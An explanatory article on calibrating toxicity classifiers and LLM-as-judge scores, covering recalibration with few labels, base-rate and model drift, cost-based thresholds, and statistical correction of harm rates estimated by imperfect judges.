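People usually choose a prompted judge to avoid paying for human labels, and they often have none for recalibrating its scores. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 study how few labels are enough, and their answers don't agree very well.

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) used Platt scaling and isotonic regression to correct language models' confidence in their answers to mathematics questions, and found that 50 labelled examples were enough to improve calibration substantially. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) rescaled judges' ratings with a straight line fitted to human ratings, and found that with fewer than about 40 rated items the benefit was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

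Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, used even fewer labels. For eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summaries and computer code, they asked language models to state the probability that an answer was correct. In their main experiment, with eight small judges, they fitted a temperature to 16 labelled answers from the task at hand. This made the Brier score worse in 9% of cases, compared with 12% for Platt scaling with the same 16 labels and 34% for a Platt map fitted on a different task.

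The average Brier score fell from 0.414 to 0.243, slightly better than the 0.25 a program would get by returning 0.5 for every answer. Most of the improvement came from moving the judges' overconfident scores toward 0.5. Better judges gave more informative scores after recalibration. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling on 16 labels reduced the average Brier score from 0.299 to 0.181, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the score fell from 0.232 to 0.180.

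I would be wary of recalibrating safety scores with only 16 labels. Afrin and Shihab's labels came from automatic checks of correctness, not from people who might disagree, and each test used only 24 answers. Violations can also be much rarer than wrong answers. At the newspaper's rate of 8%, a random sample of 16 comments contains no violations about a quarter of the time, and Platt scaling would then push every score towards 0. The number of violations in a sample is a better guide to whether it is large enough than the total number of comments, which is another reason to sample across the score range.

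A developer can also put the human-rated items into the judge's prompt as examples, instead of correcting its output. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* found this worked better than rescaling with the same items. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) found the reverse. There, examples in the prompt did poorly, while logistic regression on a small number of human labels beat the raw judgments on accuracy, calibration error and log loss. A developer with a few dozen labels can try both and compare them on held-out items.

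#### Ratings that are not probabilities

Judges that rate texts from 1 to 10 need a different correction if the aim is to match human ratings. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) used 32 conversations with human scores to adjust how judges scored the success of a conversation. One of the methods it compared matches the mean and standard deviation:

s′ = μ(human) + σ(human) × (s − μ(judge)) / σ(judge)

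Choosing the 32 conversations carefully gave better results than drawing them at random, but the advantage had nearly disappeared by 128 conversations. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) matches the whole distribution of the judge's ratings to the distribution of human ratings, so a rating in the judge's top tenth becomes a rating in the human top tenth.

Such methods make the distribution of the judge's ratings resemble that of human ratings, which is useful for comparing judges. They don't ensure that any particular rating is right. Even if a judge rated conversations at random, these methods could match its ratings perfectly to the human distribution.

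### What no map can repair

A strictly increasing map keeps the comments in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUC. Perspective's AUC on the election tweets was 0.899 before the correction and would stay the same after any such map. Isotonic regression can change the AUC slightly by creating ties, and in Afrin and Shihab's experiment the average fell from 0.611 to 0.589. If a newspaper's classifier scores friendly swearing above threats, recalibration won't correct the order, and the newspaper needs a better classifier.

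Recalibrating a score changes which items pass a threshold, so the threshold has to change too. The newspaper's Platt map turns a raw score of 0.8 into about 0.51, so if its software still removes only comments that score above 0.8, it will leave up most of the comments it used to remove. Afrin and Shihab saw a similar effect when they kept a threshold of 0.5 for accepting answers. Platt scaling, fitted on the other tasks, cut the share of answers accepted from 74% to 37% and made the decisions worse by their measure.

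A recalibration map also cannot separate tied scores, such as those of the reasoning guard in Na's study. If 60 of 100 answers that score exactly 1 are harmful, the best a map can do is return 0.6 for all 100.

The map is also specific to the texts and raters used to fit it. A map fitted on the news site would overstate the risk on the gaming forum because of the forum's friendly swearing. The annotator who found 103 toxic tweets and the one who found 12 read the same 1,000 tweets, with the same classifier scores, so a map fitted to one annotator's labels would be badly wrong for the other's. Anyone who publishes a corrected score should therefore also publish the date, the source of the texts, the question put to the raters and the version of the classifier.

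## What happens when the texts or the model change

In September, 70% of the newspaper's comments that scored near 0.9 broke its rules. That figure is an average over all the comments with that score. An election may bring in other kinds of comments, the editors may rewrite the rules, or the developer may update the classifier. Each of these changes affects which comments score near 0.9 or which of them break the rules, so a map from scores to probabilities fitted in September can be wrong by November. Differences in texts and labeling rules are also one likely reason why the ECEs that Liu and colleagues measured for the same guard varied so much between benchmarks.

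### When only the base rate changes

A rise or fall in the share of toxic texts is the easiest change to correct. Let π be the old base rate. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a text with score s is toxic are

P(toxic | s) / P(harmless | s) = π / (1 − π) × P(s | toxic) / P(s | harmless)

The last fraction compares how often toxic and harmless texts get this score. If it stays the same when the base rate moves to π′, dividing the new equation by the old one gives

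new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

A score of 0.8 that is correct on a balanced set corresponds to odds of 4, where the base-rate odds are 1. On a site where 2% of texts are toxic, the base-rate odds are 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. The same score then corresponds to odds of 4 × 0.0204 = 0.082, a probability of about 7.5%.

Counting texts gives the same answer. Suppose 8% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones score 0.8. Among 10,000 texts of each kind, 800 toxic and 200 harmless texts get that score, so 80% of the texts with that score are toxic. On a site with 200 toxic comments and 9,800 harmless ones, 16 toxic and 196 harmless comments get that score, so only about 7.5% of the 212 are toxic.

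The correction can also raise a score. If a coordinated attack raises a site's toxic share from 2% to 10%, a score of 0.3 that was correct before the attack should become 0.7. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, writes the correction on the logit scale, where it adds the same constant to every score.

The new base rate is often unknown, but *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) shows how to estimate it from unlabelled texts. The procedure corrects every score using a guess at the base rate, takes the average of the corrected scores as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. Suppose a classifier calibrated on a balanced set returns only 0.1 and 0.8, and 300 of 1,000 new comments score 0.8. The average score is 0.31. Correcting the scores for that base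 rate gives an average of 0.23, the next round gives 0.18, and the estimates settle at about 0.10. At that base rate, the score of 0.8 becomes 0.32.

Saerens and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data, using a classifier trained on balanced classes. It estimated a true base rate of 10% as 14.7% and a true rate of 20% as 21.4%. These are good results, but they had built the test sets so that only the base rate changed.

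### Testing the assumption

The formula works only if toxic texts and harmless texts each look the same as before. A new slur that the classifier doesn't recognise can break this condition. Toxic comments then score lower, and the procedure for unlabelled texts may give a lower estimate of toxicity even though toxic comments have become more common.

The newspaper can test the requirement by labelling a second sample. In September, 43% of its violations and 1.6% of its harmless comments scored above 0.7. Suppose a random sample in November contains 100 violations, and only 20 of them score above 0.7. The margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so chance can't explain the fall from 43% to 20%. The newspaper should then fit a new map instead of using the formula. If it samples extra high-scoring comments, it must weight them back to their real share before calculating these percentages,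 because, as Wu and Resnick point out, sampling by score distorts them.

A rougher check needs no labels. Whatever the base rate, the share of all comments scoring above 0.7 must lie between 1.6%, the share for harmless comments, and 43%, the share for violations. If only 0.5% of a large month's comments score above 0.7, something other than the base rate has changed. Saerens and colleagues also offer a statistical test, but it only checks whether the base rate has changed and assumes that the formula's requirement holds.

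The formula can also show whether a change in base rate is a plausible explanation for a known discrepancy. In Vidgen and colleagues' election tweets, a Perspective score of 0.7 corresponded to only about a 0.2 probability of being toxic, so the odds were multiplied by 0.107, from 2.33 to 0.25. Starting from a balanced set, a change in base rate alone would produce this drop only if about 10% of the tweets were toxic. If the true share was 3%, the formula would turn 0.7 into 0.07, and something else must have raised the probability to 0.2.

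#### When the map should stay as it is

The base rate can also change without requiring a correction. Wu and Resnick contrast the formula's requirement with a *stable calibration curve*, where texts with a given score are as likely to be toxic as before and only the number of texts at each score has changed. They consider a stable curve more natural for toxicity because the words cause readers to object, whereas a disease causes the symptoms that a test detects.

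Choosing the wrong assumption can produce large errors. Wu and Resnick simulated a weak classifier and a population in which 60% of the texts were positive. The formula's requirement held, but a method that assumed a stable curve estimated 24%. In another simulation, the curve was stable and 33% of the texts were positive, but a method that assumed that the formula's requirement held estimated 98%. With a strong classifier, the corresponding errors were 7 and 3 percentage points.

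The curve can change even if every reader always reacts to the same words in the same way. In the example of insults and friendly swearing that both scored 0.8, it moves when one kind of text becomes more common among texts with that score. Wu and Resnick found that the curve differed between platforms. They had crowd workers label 3,460 comments on news stories from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, and a comment with a Perspective score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on the other two.

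### Other languages and dialects

Both assumptions can fail when a classifier scores text in a language it has learned poorly. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) gave Perspective pairs of sentences that differed in a word or phrase. A sentence with a common Hindi insult scored 0.10, and the same sentence with its English equivalent scored 0.97. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. No increasing function of the score can correct these errors together, because it would always rank the harmless remark about the Tamilian above the Hindi insult.

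These pairs were hand-picked, but Ghosh and colleagues also searched for such words systematically. They collected 73 million tweets from seven countries. For each country, they found words that were unusually common in tweets Perspective scored as toxic, then put those words into 33 template sentences to see how the scores changed. People from each country also rated how offensive the words were. Indian raters saw no significant difference in offensiveness between words that raised the scores, including "muslim", and words that barely affected them. Nigerian raters did find the words that raised the scores more offensive, so researchers need to ask people in the country concerned to determine which increases are errors.

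Errors can also affect a whole language. Nogara, Pierri and Cresci (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, found that Perspective scored German texts significantly higher than texts in other languages, and that the difference persisted across translations, topics and sources. Translations keep the content roughly the same, so a higher base rate of toxicity in German is an unlikely explanation. For Hindi, *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) applied a threshold of only 0.2 to about 20 million posts, after comparing Perspective's scores with the judgments of Hindi-reading students at Brown University. Setting the threshold this way is much better than borrowing one from English, although students at an American university may judge posts differently from the platform's users. Similar errors affect dialects within English, and Hartmann and colleagues list African-American English among the kinds of text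 that Perspective flagged too often.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 decision models, which return a probability for each possible answer so that other software can act on it. The models answered the same questions, on topics from general knowledge to toxicity, in English and 13 other languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points on average, but confidence fell by only 1.8. They then chose a confidence threshold above which 95% of the English answers were right. Above the same threshold in Tamil, 90.0% were right, so the error rate doubled.

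Toxicity was among the hardest tasks to transfer across languages. On human-translated toxicity questions, accuracy fell by 37 points in Swahili and 20 in Thai. Tests that use machine translation can hide such losses. Du and colleagues compared human and machine translations of the same questions on two other benchmarks, and the models did better on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons. A site that tests its classifier on machine-translated comments may therefore overestimate the classifier's accuracy on comments its users write.

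A modest number of labels from the new setting helps considerably. Choosing a new threshold for each language raised accuracy outside English from 92.5% to 93.7% with 50 labelled questions, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500. But fewer answers then passed the threshold, 73% on average and 60% in Tamil, compared with 85% in English. The confidence scores also separated right answers from wrong ones less well outside English, which a new threshold can't change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives a more optimistic view, citing a study in which 50 labelled examples recovered most of the lost calibration.

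### Model-written text and missing context

Jigsaw trained Perspective on people's comments, so its scores may mean something different for text from language models. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* compared its scores with human ratings of such text, using 300 samples per model and at least three raters per sample. For an ordinary language model, raters were more likely to call a continuation toxic when its score was higher. This relationship no longer held after the researchers applied strong measures to reduce toxicity. Raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored as likely toxic to be harmless.

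One of those measures was a filter that used a separate toxicity classifier to choose among several continuations. Suppose 100 continuations have high Perspective scores, and 80 of them really are toxic. If the filter removes 90% of the toxic ones and 10% of the harmless ones, 8 toxic and 18 harmless continuations remain. Only 31% of the remaining high-scoring continuations are toxic, though Perspective hasn't changed.

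In the study, scores and human ratings tended to agree better on longer continuations. The usual test stops each continuation after 20 tokens, which may cut a harmless word short and leave a rude one. It can also give a reader too little text to judge what the continuation means.

Comments from people can lack context too. "Good, they deserved it" could appear under a report on a football defeat or a report on an attack on a mosque. A classifier that reads only the comment must give it the same score in both places. If almost no reader objects in the first case and 90% object in the second, the correct score is an average that depends on how often the comment appears under each report. It is about 9% if one in ten of these comments is about the attack, and 45% if half are. Raters who see only the comment can't reveal this problem, because they lack the same context as the classifier.

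### Texts selected because of their score

Sampling by score did not harm the newspaper's map, but it causes problems when someone treats the selected texts as an ordinary sample or compares their original scores with those from another classifier.

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 sentences are toxic. Classifier A flags 80% of the toxic sentences and 1% of the harmless ones, or 800 toxic and 990 harmless sentences. Classifier B has the same error rates, so it also flags 1,790 sentences, but it makes its mistakes on mostly different ones. Of the 1,790 sentences that A flagged, B flags 640 toxic ones and about 10 harmless ones. A researcher who studied only those 1,790 sentences would find that B flags 64% fewer than A and might wrongly conclude that B is more lenient. The researcher's sample contains all 990 harmless sentences that A wrongly flagged, but only about 10 of the 990 that B wrongly flags.

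People can select texts by score without meaning to. If a site warns commenters that their draft scored 0.85 and lets them reword it, some will respell an insult so the classifier doesn't recognise it. The published comments near 0.7 will then include disguised insults that weren't in the data used to fit the old map. The base-rate formula won't help, because Saerens and colleagues derived it for samples chosen by label, not by content.

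### When the judge changes

A developer can change a classifier's scores by updating the model, even if the texts and readers stay the same. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect for Perspective by rescoring the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* in February 2023. The original scores dated from before September 2020, and prompts above 0.5 counted as toxic. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The paper reports a 49% fall in the number of toxic prompts, but its counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

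Many of the new scores were clearly better. The score for the opening of a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Scores for some phrases with unusual compound swearwords rose sharply. So even an update that improves a classifier can make its old and new scores incomparable.

Part of the fall may also come from how the sentences were selected. The dataset originally contained 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's scale, far more high-scoring sentences than a random sample would contain, so some fall was likely even if the new version was no more lenient overall. After the re-scoring, only 5,228 sentences remained in the top quarter. But Perspective probably became more lenient too, since Wu and Resnick saw its scores for ordinary comments on news stories drop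 suddenly in May 2022.

Pozzobon and colleagues then turned to HELM, a public benchmark that listed 37 language models at the time. Each model had written five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts, and HELM kept the scores from when it added each model. In April 2023 the researchers re-scored all the continuations. The share of toxic continuations changed for only 13 models, but 24 models moved in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 improved from 35th place to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places although its share stayed at 10.1%. Many models had similar shares, so small changes in the scores reordered them, though the least toxic models hardly moved.

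New methods can benefit unfairly from such changes. UDDIA, a technique for making language models less toxic, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, which fell to 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the same continuations months later. Anyone who compared a newly scored method with the published 33.2% would have credited the method with an improvement that came from changes in Perspective's scoring.

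### A monitoring routine

*Version pinning* means requesting a named version of the judge that the developer promises not to alter. This prevents silent updates to the judge, but it doesn't help detect changes in the texts or the raters. Perspective never offered version pinning. According to Hartmann and colleagues, OpenAI may change the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest", so a developer who uses that name should at least record the date of every score. For a prompted judge, the version includes the instructions, the written policy, the temperature and the way the software extracts the number.

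A *fixed reference set* is a set of texts that the site stores and re-scores regularly, say once a week. Since the texts stay the same, any change in their scores must come from the judge or from noise between runs. The site can measure that noise by scoring the set several times on the first day. If the texts also have human labels, the site can fit a new map immediately. Wu and Resnick did this when Perspective changed in May 2022. They scored their labelled comments from August 2021 with both versions and fitted a curve for each, and their estimates of toxicity showed no sharp break at the update. But they had no labels for comments from 2022, so they couldn't confirm that the curves still fitted them.

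*Periodic relabelling* covers that gap. The site repeats its calibration check on a random sample of new comments. It should also slip in some comments from earlier batches. If reviewers now label those differently, the reviewers or the rules have changed.

| What has changed | Scores on the reference set | Map on newly labelled comments | New labels on old comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | Change | Usually wrong | Same |
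| Only the base rate | Same | Wrong, but the formula corrects it | Same |
| Language, slang or topic | Same | Often wrong, and needs refitting | Same |
| Reviewers or rules | Same | Often wrong, and needs refitting | Change |

If the violation rate among the newspaper's top-scoring comments falls from 70% to 50%, labeling 100 new comments from that score range will measure the new rate to within about 10 percentage points, which is enough to detect the fall. It might be sensible to label a new sample every quarter, and also whenever the judge is updated, the rules change or users who write in another language arrive.

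A reference set is also useful when a service closes. A newspaper that has to replace Perspective can score its labelled comments with the new judge and fit a new map without paying for more labels. To link the two sets of scores directly, the newspaper needs texts that both judges have scored, so it should save Perspective's scores for its reference set before the service closes.

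## From scores to decisions and reported rates

A site that removes a comment and a researcher who reports a harm rate may start from the same scores but need different things from them. The site needs a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

### A threshold from the cost of mistakes

Suppose a comment has a probability p of breaking the newspaper's rules. If the site removes it, the removal is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false flag). If the site leaves it up, the expected cost is p × C(miss). Removing the comment is the cheaper choice when

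p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false flag)

which rearranges to

p > C(false flag) / (C(false flag) + C(miss))

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false flag, the threshold for removing a comment is a probability of 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. For ten comments that each have a 0.1 probability of being toxic, removing them all produces nine false flags on average and leaving them all produces one miss, so the two choices are equally bad.

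The formula also works in reverse, from a threshold to the relative weight of the two errors. A threshold of 0.8, the default in the Coral add-on, suits a newspaper that considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as a missed violation, provided the scores are calibrated to its own rules.

In September, only 20% of the newspaper's comments with scores near 0.5 broke its rules. If a miss is twice as bad as a false flag, the threshold is 1/3, and an editor who applies it to the raw scores will remove all the comments near 0.5. For every 100 of them, the site makes 80 wrongful removals to avoid 20 misses, which are only as bad as 40 wrongful removals. The editor can instead apply the threshold to corrected scores, or use the raw score that corresponds to 1/3, which is about 0.67 on the newspaper's Platt map.

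The probability must also describe the event that determines whether a decision is an error. If a false flag means removing a permitted comment, p has to be the probability of a rule violation, not the share of readers who would object. The harm from an error can also depend on the kind of text. A site might consider a missed threat 99 times as bad as a false flag but a missed insult only as bad as one, which gives thresholds of 0.01 for threats and 0.5 for insults.

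### Thresholds that need only a good ranking

Many sites find it hard to judge how much harm a missed insult does. They can limit the false-positive rate instead, for example by accepting flags on 1% of harmless comments. To do this, the newspaper would score a random sample of 1,000 comments that reviewers found harmless and set the threshold between the tenth-highest and eleventh-highest scores.

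Calibration doesn't matter here, because if the developer halved every score, the threshold would halve too and the site would flag the same comments. But the sample has to be large and resemble the harmless comments that the site will receive in future. With a sample of 1,000, the true share of harmless comments above the threshold could easily be from 0.4% to 1.6%.

A false-positive budget doesn't determine what share of flags are correct. Suppose the threshold catches half of all toxic comments and flags 1% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 comments of which 2% are toxic, the site flags 100 toxic comments and 98 harmless ones. If only 0.2% are toxic, it flags 10 toxic comments and about 100 harmless ones.

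Researchers who want most of their flags to be correct sometimes choose the threshold by precision instead, which depends on the base rate of the labelled sample. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) compared several Perspective models with human labels at every threshold in steps of 0.01. Only the model for severe toxicity reached a precision of 0.75, at a threshold of 0.9. But the labelled dataset deliberately under-represented non-toxic comments, so precision may differ on a random sample from Reddit, according to the study. A precision of 0.75 means three toxic comments for every harmless one above the threshold. If the dataset had kept all the toxic comments but only one in five harmless ones, the ratio in the full data would be three to five, and the precision would be 0.375.

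### Sending uncertain texts to a person

A site can also *defer*, which means letting a person decide. If a review costs R and the reviewer is always right, deferring is the cheapest choice when

R / C(miss) < p < 1 − R / C(false flag)

If a false flag costs 1, a miss 9 and a review 0.5, the site should leave up comments that score below 0.056, remove those that score above 0.5 and send the rest to a reviewer. If a review cost more than 0.9, the site should never use one, because the better choice between leaving a comment up and removing it never has an expected cost above 0.9.

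*UniGuard* tested deferral with a small guard model. Its developers rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several formats, such as conversations and logs of AI agents using tools. During training, they penalised the guard when its confidence in one version of a case differed from the probability it gave to the right label in the other versions. The penalty was twice as heavy for overconfidence as for underconfidence.

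They then used held-out cases to choose a confidence threshold at which the guard would decide at least 80% of cases itself, and applied that threshold to three benchmarks in unfamiliar formats. They did the same for a version trained without the penalty.

| Benchmark | Decided by the guard, with penalty | F1 on those | Decided by the guard, without penalty | F1 on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 73% | 75.0 | 34% | 87.5 |
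| PolicyGuardBench | 78% | 67.2 | 42% | 79.9 |
| DynaBench | 76% | 82.3 | 41% | 85.4 |

With the penalty, the guard's workload stayed close to the plan. Without it, reviewers would have received about 60% of cases instead of 20%. The guard without the penalty has higher F1 scores, but they cover only the cases in which it was most confident. When both versions had to judge every case, their F1 scores differed by at most about two points.

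The test therefore shows that a calibrated guard makes the number of deferred cases more predictable. It doesn't show that the guard's confidence scores are better at separating its correct verdicts from its mistakes. Testing that would require comparing F1 with the same share of cases deferred. A single confidence threshold also treats "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts alike, whereas in the example with costs, the site should accept "unsafe" at 50% confidence but "safe" only above 94%.

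### Counting texts or adding up probabilities

Reporting a rate doesn't require a decision about any single text. The simplest method is to count the texts above a threshold, but the count is right only if the number of false flags equals the number of misses. In the newspaper's sample of 1,000 comments, reviewers found 81 violations, while 50 comments scored above 0.7 and 200 scored above 0.3.

Adding up calibrated scores, as Vidgen and colleagues did with the election tweets, avoids this problem and requires no threshold. The newspaper's corrected scores add up to about 81. After calibrating Perspective's scores, Wu and Resnick estimated that 12.9% of comments on news topics were toxic on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter and 7.8% on Reddit.

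Small errors in low scores matter more for a total than for moderation. Moderators would treat a comment with a 2% chance of breaking the rules the same as one with a 3% chance, but if 8,000 of 10,000 comments have such low scores, that difference adds 80 violations to a total of about 810. A site therefore needs plenty of labels for low-scoring comments to estimate its violation rate accurately, and labels near its threshold to remove the right comments.

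### Correcting a flagged rate for the judge's errors

Often the only available output is a yes or no for each text, so there are no scores to add up. We can still correct the flagged rate if we know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Its *sensitivity* is the fraction of harmful texts that it flags, also called recall. Its *specificity* is the fraction of harmless texts that it doesn't flag. If a fraction θ of the texts are harmful, the judge flags

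flagged rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term counts the correct flags and the second the false ones. Solving for θ gives

θ = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of texts, the estimated harm rate is 0.05 / 0.85, or 5.9%. Among 10,000 texts, the 1,000 flagged would then include 529 of the 588 harmful texts and 471 of the 9,412 harmless ones.

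The formula can give a negative result. If the same judge flagged only 3% of texts, the estimate would be −2.4%, because a judge with that specificity should flag about 5% of texts even when none are harmful. Either chance has produced a low count or the specificity is different for these texts.

The correction formula and the sum of calibrated scores assume that different things stay the same when the texts change, so they can give quite different estimates. Suppose 10% of last month's texts were harmful, and the judge flagged 13.5%, with two thirds of those flags correct. This month it flags 30.5%. The correction formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, and gives 30%. The sum assumes instead that two thirds of flags are still correct and that about 1% of unflagged texts are still harmful, and gives only 21%. Wu and Resnick note that the sum's assumption mutes changes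 in the scores, while the correction formula's assumption amplifies them, sometimes to an estimate of 0% or 100%.

### The same answers under four judges

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers to harmful requests, taken from HarmBench's validation set. Each label was the majority vote of three people. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, and the other three were small general-purpose models given a short rubric.

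Gao reports precision, recall and accuracy. We calculated the last two columns of this table from Gao's figures, which imply that about 270 of the 596 answers (45%) were harmful.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Precision | Specificity | Share of answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.974 | 0.835 | 0.84 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.648 | 0.810 | 0.87 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.174 | 0.940 | 0.99 | 8% |
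| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.059 | 0.889 | 0.99 | 3% |

A paper could therefore report a harm rate of 53% or 3% for the same answers, depending on its judge.

The classifier's precision of 0.835 also applies only where nearly half the answers are harmful. Suppose it judges a chatbot whose answers are harmful 5% of the time, and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. It would flag 0.974 × 5% + 0.16 × 95%, or about 20% of the answers, and three quarters of the flags would be wrong. Multiplying the 20% by the published precision would still give 17%, more than three times the true rate. The correction formula gives the true 5%.

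The formula is of little use for Qwen2.5-3B. Its denominator is about 0.05, so a one-percentage-point error in the flagged rate becomes an error of about 19 points in the estimate.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

People usually have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include it. They apply the correction formula, which Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978, to language-model judges. With n texts judged, m₁ labelled harmful texts and m₀ labelled harmless ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

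[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where f is the flagged rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The first term comes from the judged texts and the other two from the human labels. Lee and colleagues also adjust the interval slightly for small samples.

Suppose the corrected rate of 5.9% came from 10,000 texts rated by the judge and human labels on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. Without the small-sample adjustment, the margin of error is 4.8 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 11%. About 97% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the judge's specificity, so labelling more harmless texts would reduce the margin much more than having the judge rate a million texts. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a few texts of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining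 labels. In this example, their rule allocates about 173 labels to harmless texts and 27 to harmful ones, which reduces the margin to 3.7 points.

In their simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, uncorrected intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of the true rate where the judge's errors nearly cancelled. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. In a test on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the corrected intervals contained the true rate at least as often, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

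#### When to ignore the judge

A team that can get 200 human labels could also label 200 randomly drawn texts and report the harmful share without using a judge. At a true rate of 5.9%, the margin of error would be 3.3 percentage points, smaller than with the corrected judge.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the judge is worth using. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity and a large number of human labels, their formula gives these ranges:

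| Sensitivity and specificity | The corrected judge beats human labels alone if the true rate is |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | never |
| 0.90 | between 17% and 83% |
| 0.95 | between 6% and 94% |
| 0.99 | between 1% and 99% |

This test is demanding because harm rates are often low, and the judge must wrongly flag a smaller share of harmless texts than the share of all texts that are harmful. Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was good enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

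A team can also combine the two kinds of evidence. *Prediction-powered inference* starts with the harmful share in a random labelled sample, and adjusts it if the judge flags the sample more or less often than the whole collection:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in sample)

Suppose people find 6% of the 200 texts harmful, and the judge flags 11% of these texts but only 10% of the whole collection. The sample probably contains slightly too many harmful texts. The best λ for this judge is about 0.5, which lowers the estimate to 5.5%. The margin of error is about 2.4 points, smaller than with either of the other methods. If the judge were useless, λ would be close to 0 and the estimate would be close to the human rate.

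The disadvantage of this method is that the labelled texts have to come from the collection the team wants to describe. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased when the labelled texts have a different base rate from the collection. They also show that the correction formula remains unbiased in this case, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets of texts.

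### Showing that a rate is below a limit

A developer may only need to show that fewer than 5% of a model's answers are harmful. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that allows for the judge's errors. The test first converts the limit on harmful answers into a limit on flagged answers. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, a 5% limit becomes 9.25%. The test then lowers the converted limit to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the judge, and the model passes only if its flagged rate is below the lowered limit.

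With 10,000 judged answers, 100 labelled harmful answers and 900 labelled harmless ones, the cut-off is 8.0%. This corresponds to a corrected harm rate of 3.5%, so a model with an estimated rate of 4% would fail despite being below the limit. With only 100 labelled harmless answers, the estimate would have to be below about 1% to pass, so a developer who wants to pass has a reason to pay for more labels.

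If a model doesn't meet the limit, the test aims to keep the risk of passing it at 5%. The paper's abstract describes this as a guarantee for finite samples, but the theorem allows an extra error that shrinks only as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may be less accurate for very small sets of labels and for rare failures, which are often what safety tests measure.

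They also derive a condition for when the test is more likely than a test on the human labels alone to pass a good model. This condition is the same as Lee and colleagues' when the true harm rate equals the limit. If the true rate is 2% and the limit is 5%, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 would meet the condition only if it flagged fewer than about one in 200 harmless answers.

Feng and colleagues tried the test on toxic comments, hate speech and answers from a chatbot. It passed more of the models that should pass than human labels alone did when the judge was good, but it could do worse when the judge was weak. Prediction-powered inference usually did better than their test, especially with poor judges. They prefer their test because it shows which errors the judge makes. Both methods assume the human labels are correct, and Feng and colleagues leave disagreement among raters for future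 work.

### Comparing two models with the same correction

A judge may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's. For example, a chatbot may repeat the harmful request when it refuses, and a judge may mistake the refusal for a harmful answer. Measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and using them for every model saves expensive labels, but it ignores any such differences between models.

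Suppose models A and B both give harmful answers 10% of the time. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.95 for A and 0.90 for B, so it flags 13.5% of A's answers and 18% of B's. Correcting both rates with A's sensitivity and specificity gives the true 10% for A but 15.3% for B. The correction therefore widens the false difference between the models from 4.5 to 5.3 points.

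The increase comes from dividing by sensitivity + specificity − 1, called *Youden's J*. In this example J is 0.85 for A, so the division enlarges a false difference only slightly. With a J of 0.3, it would more than triple it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this problem in simulations and on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions. The judges there rated answers for correctness, not harmfulness, but the arithmetic is the same.

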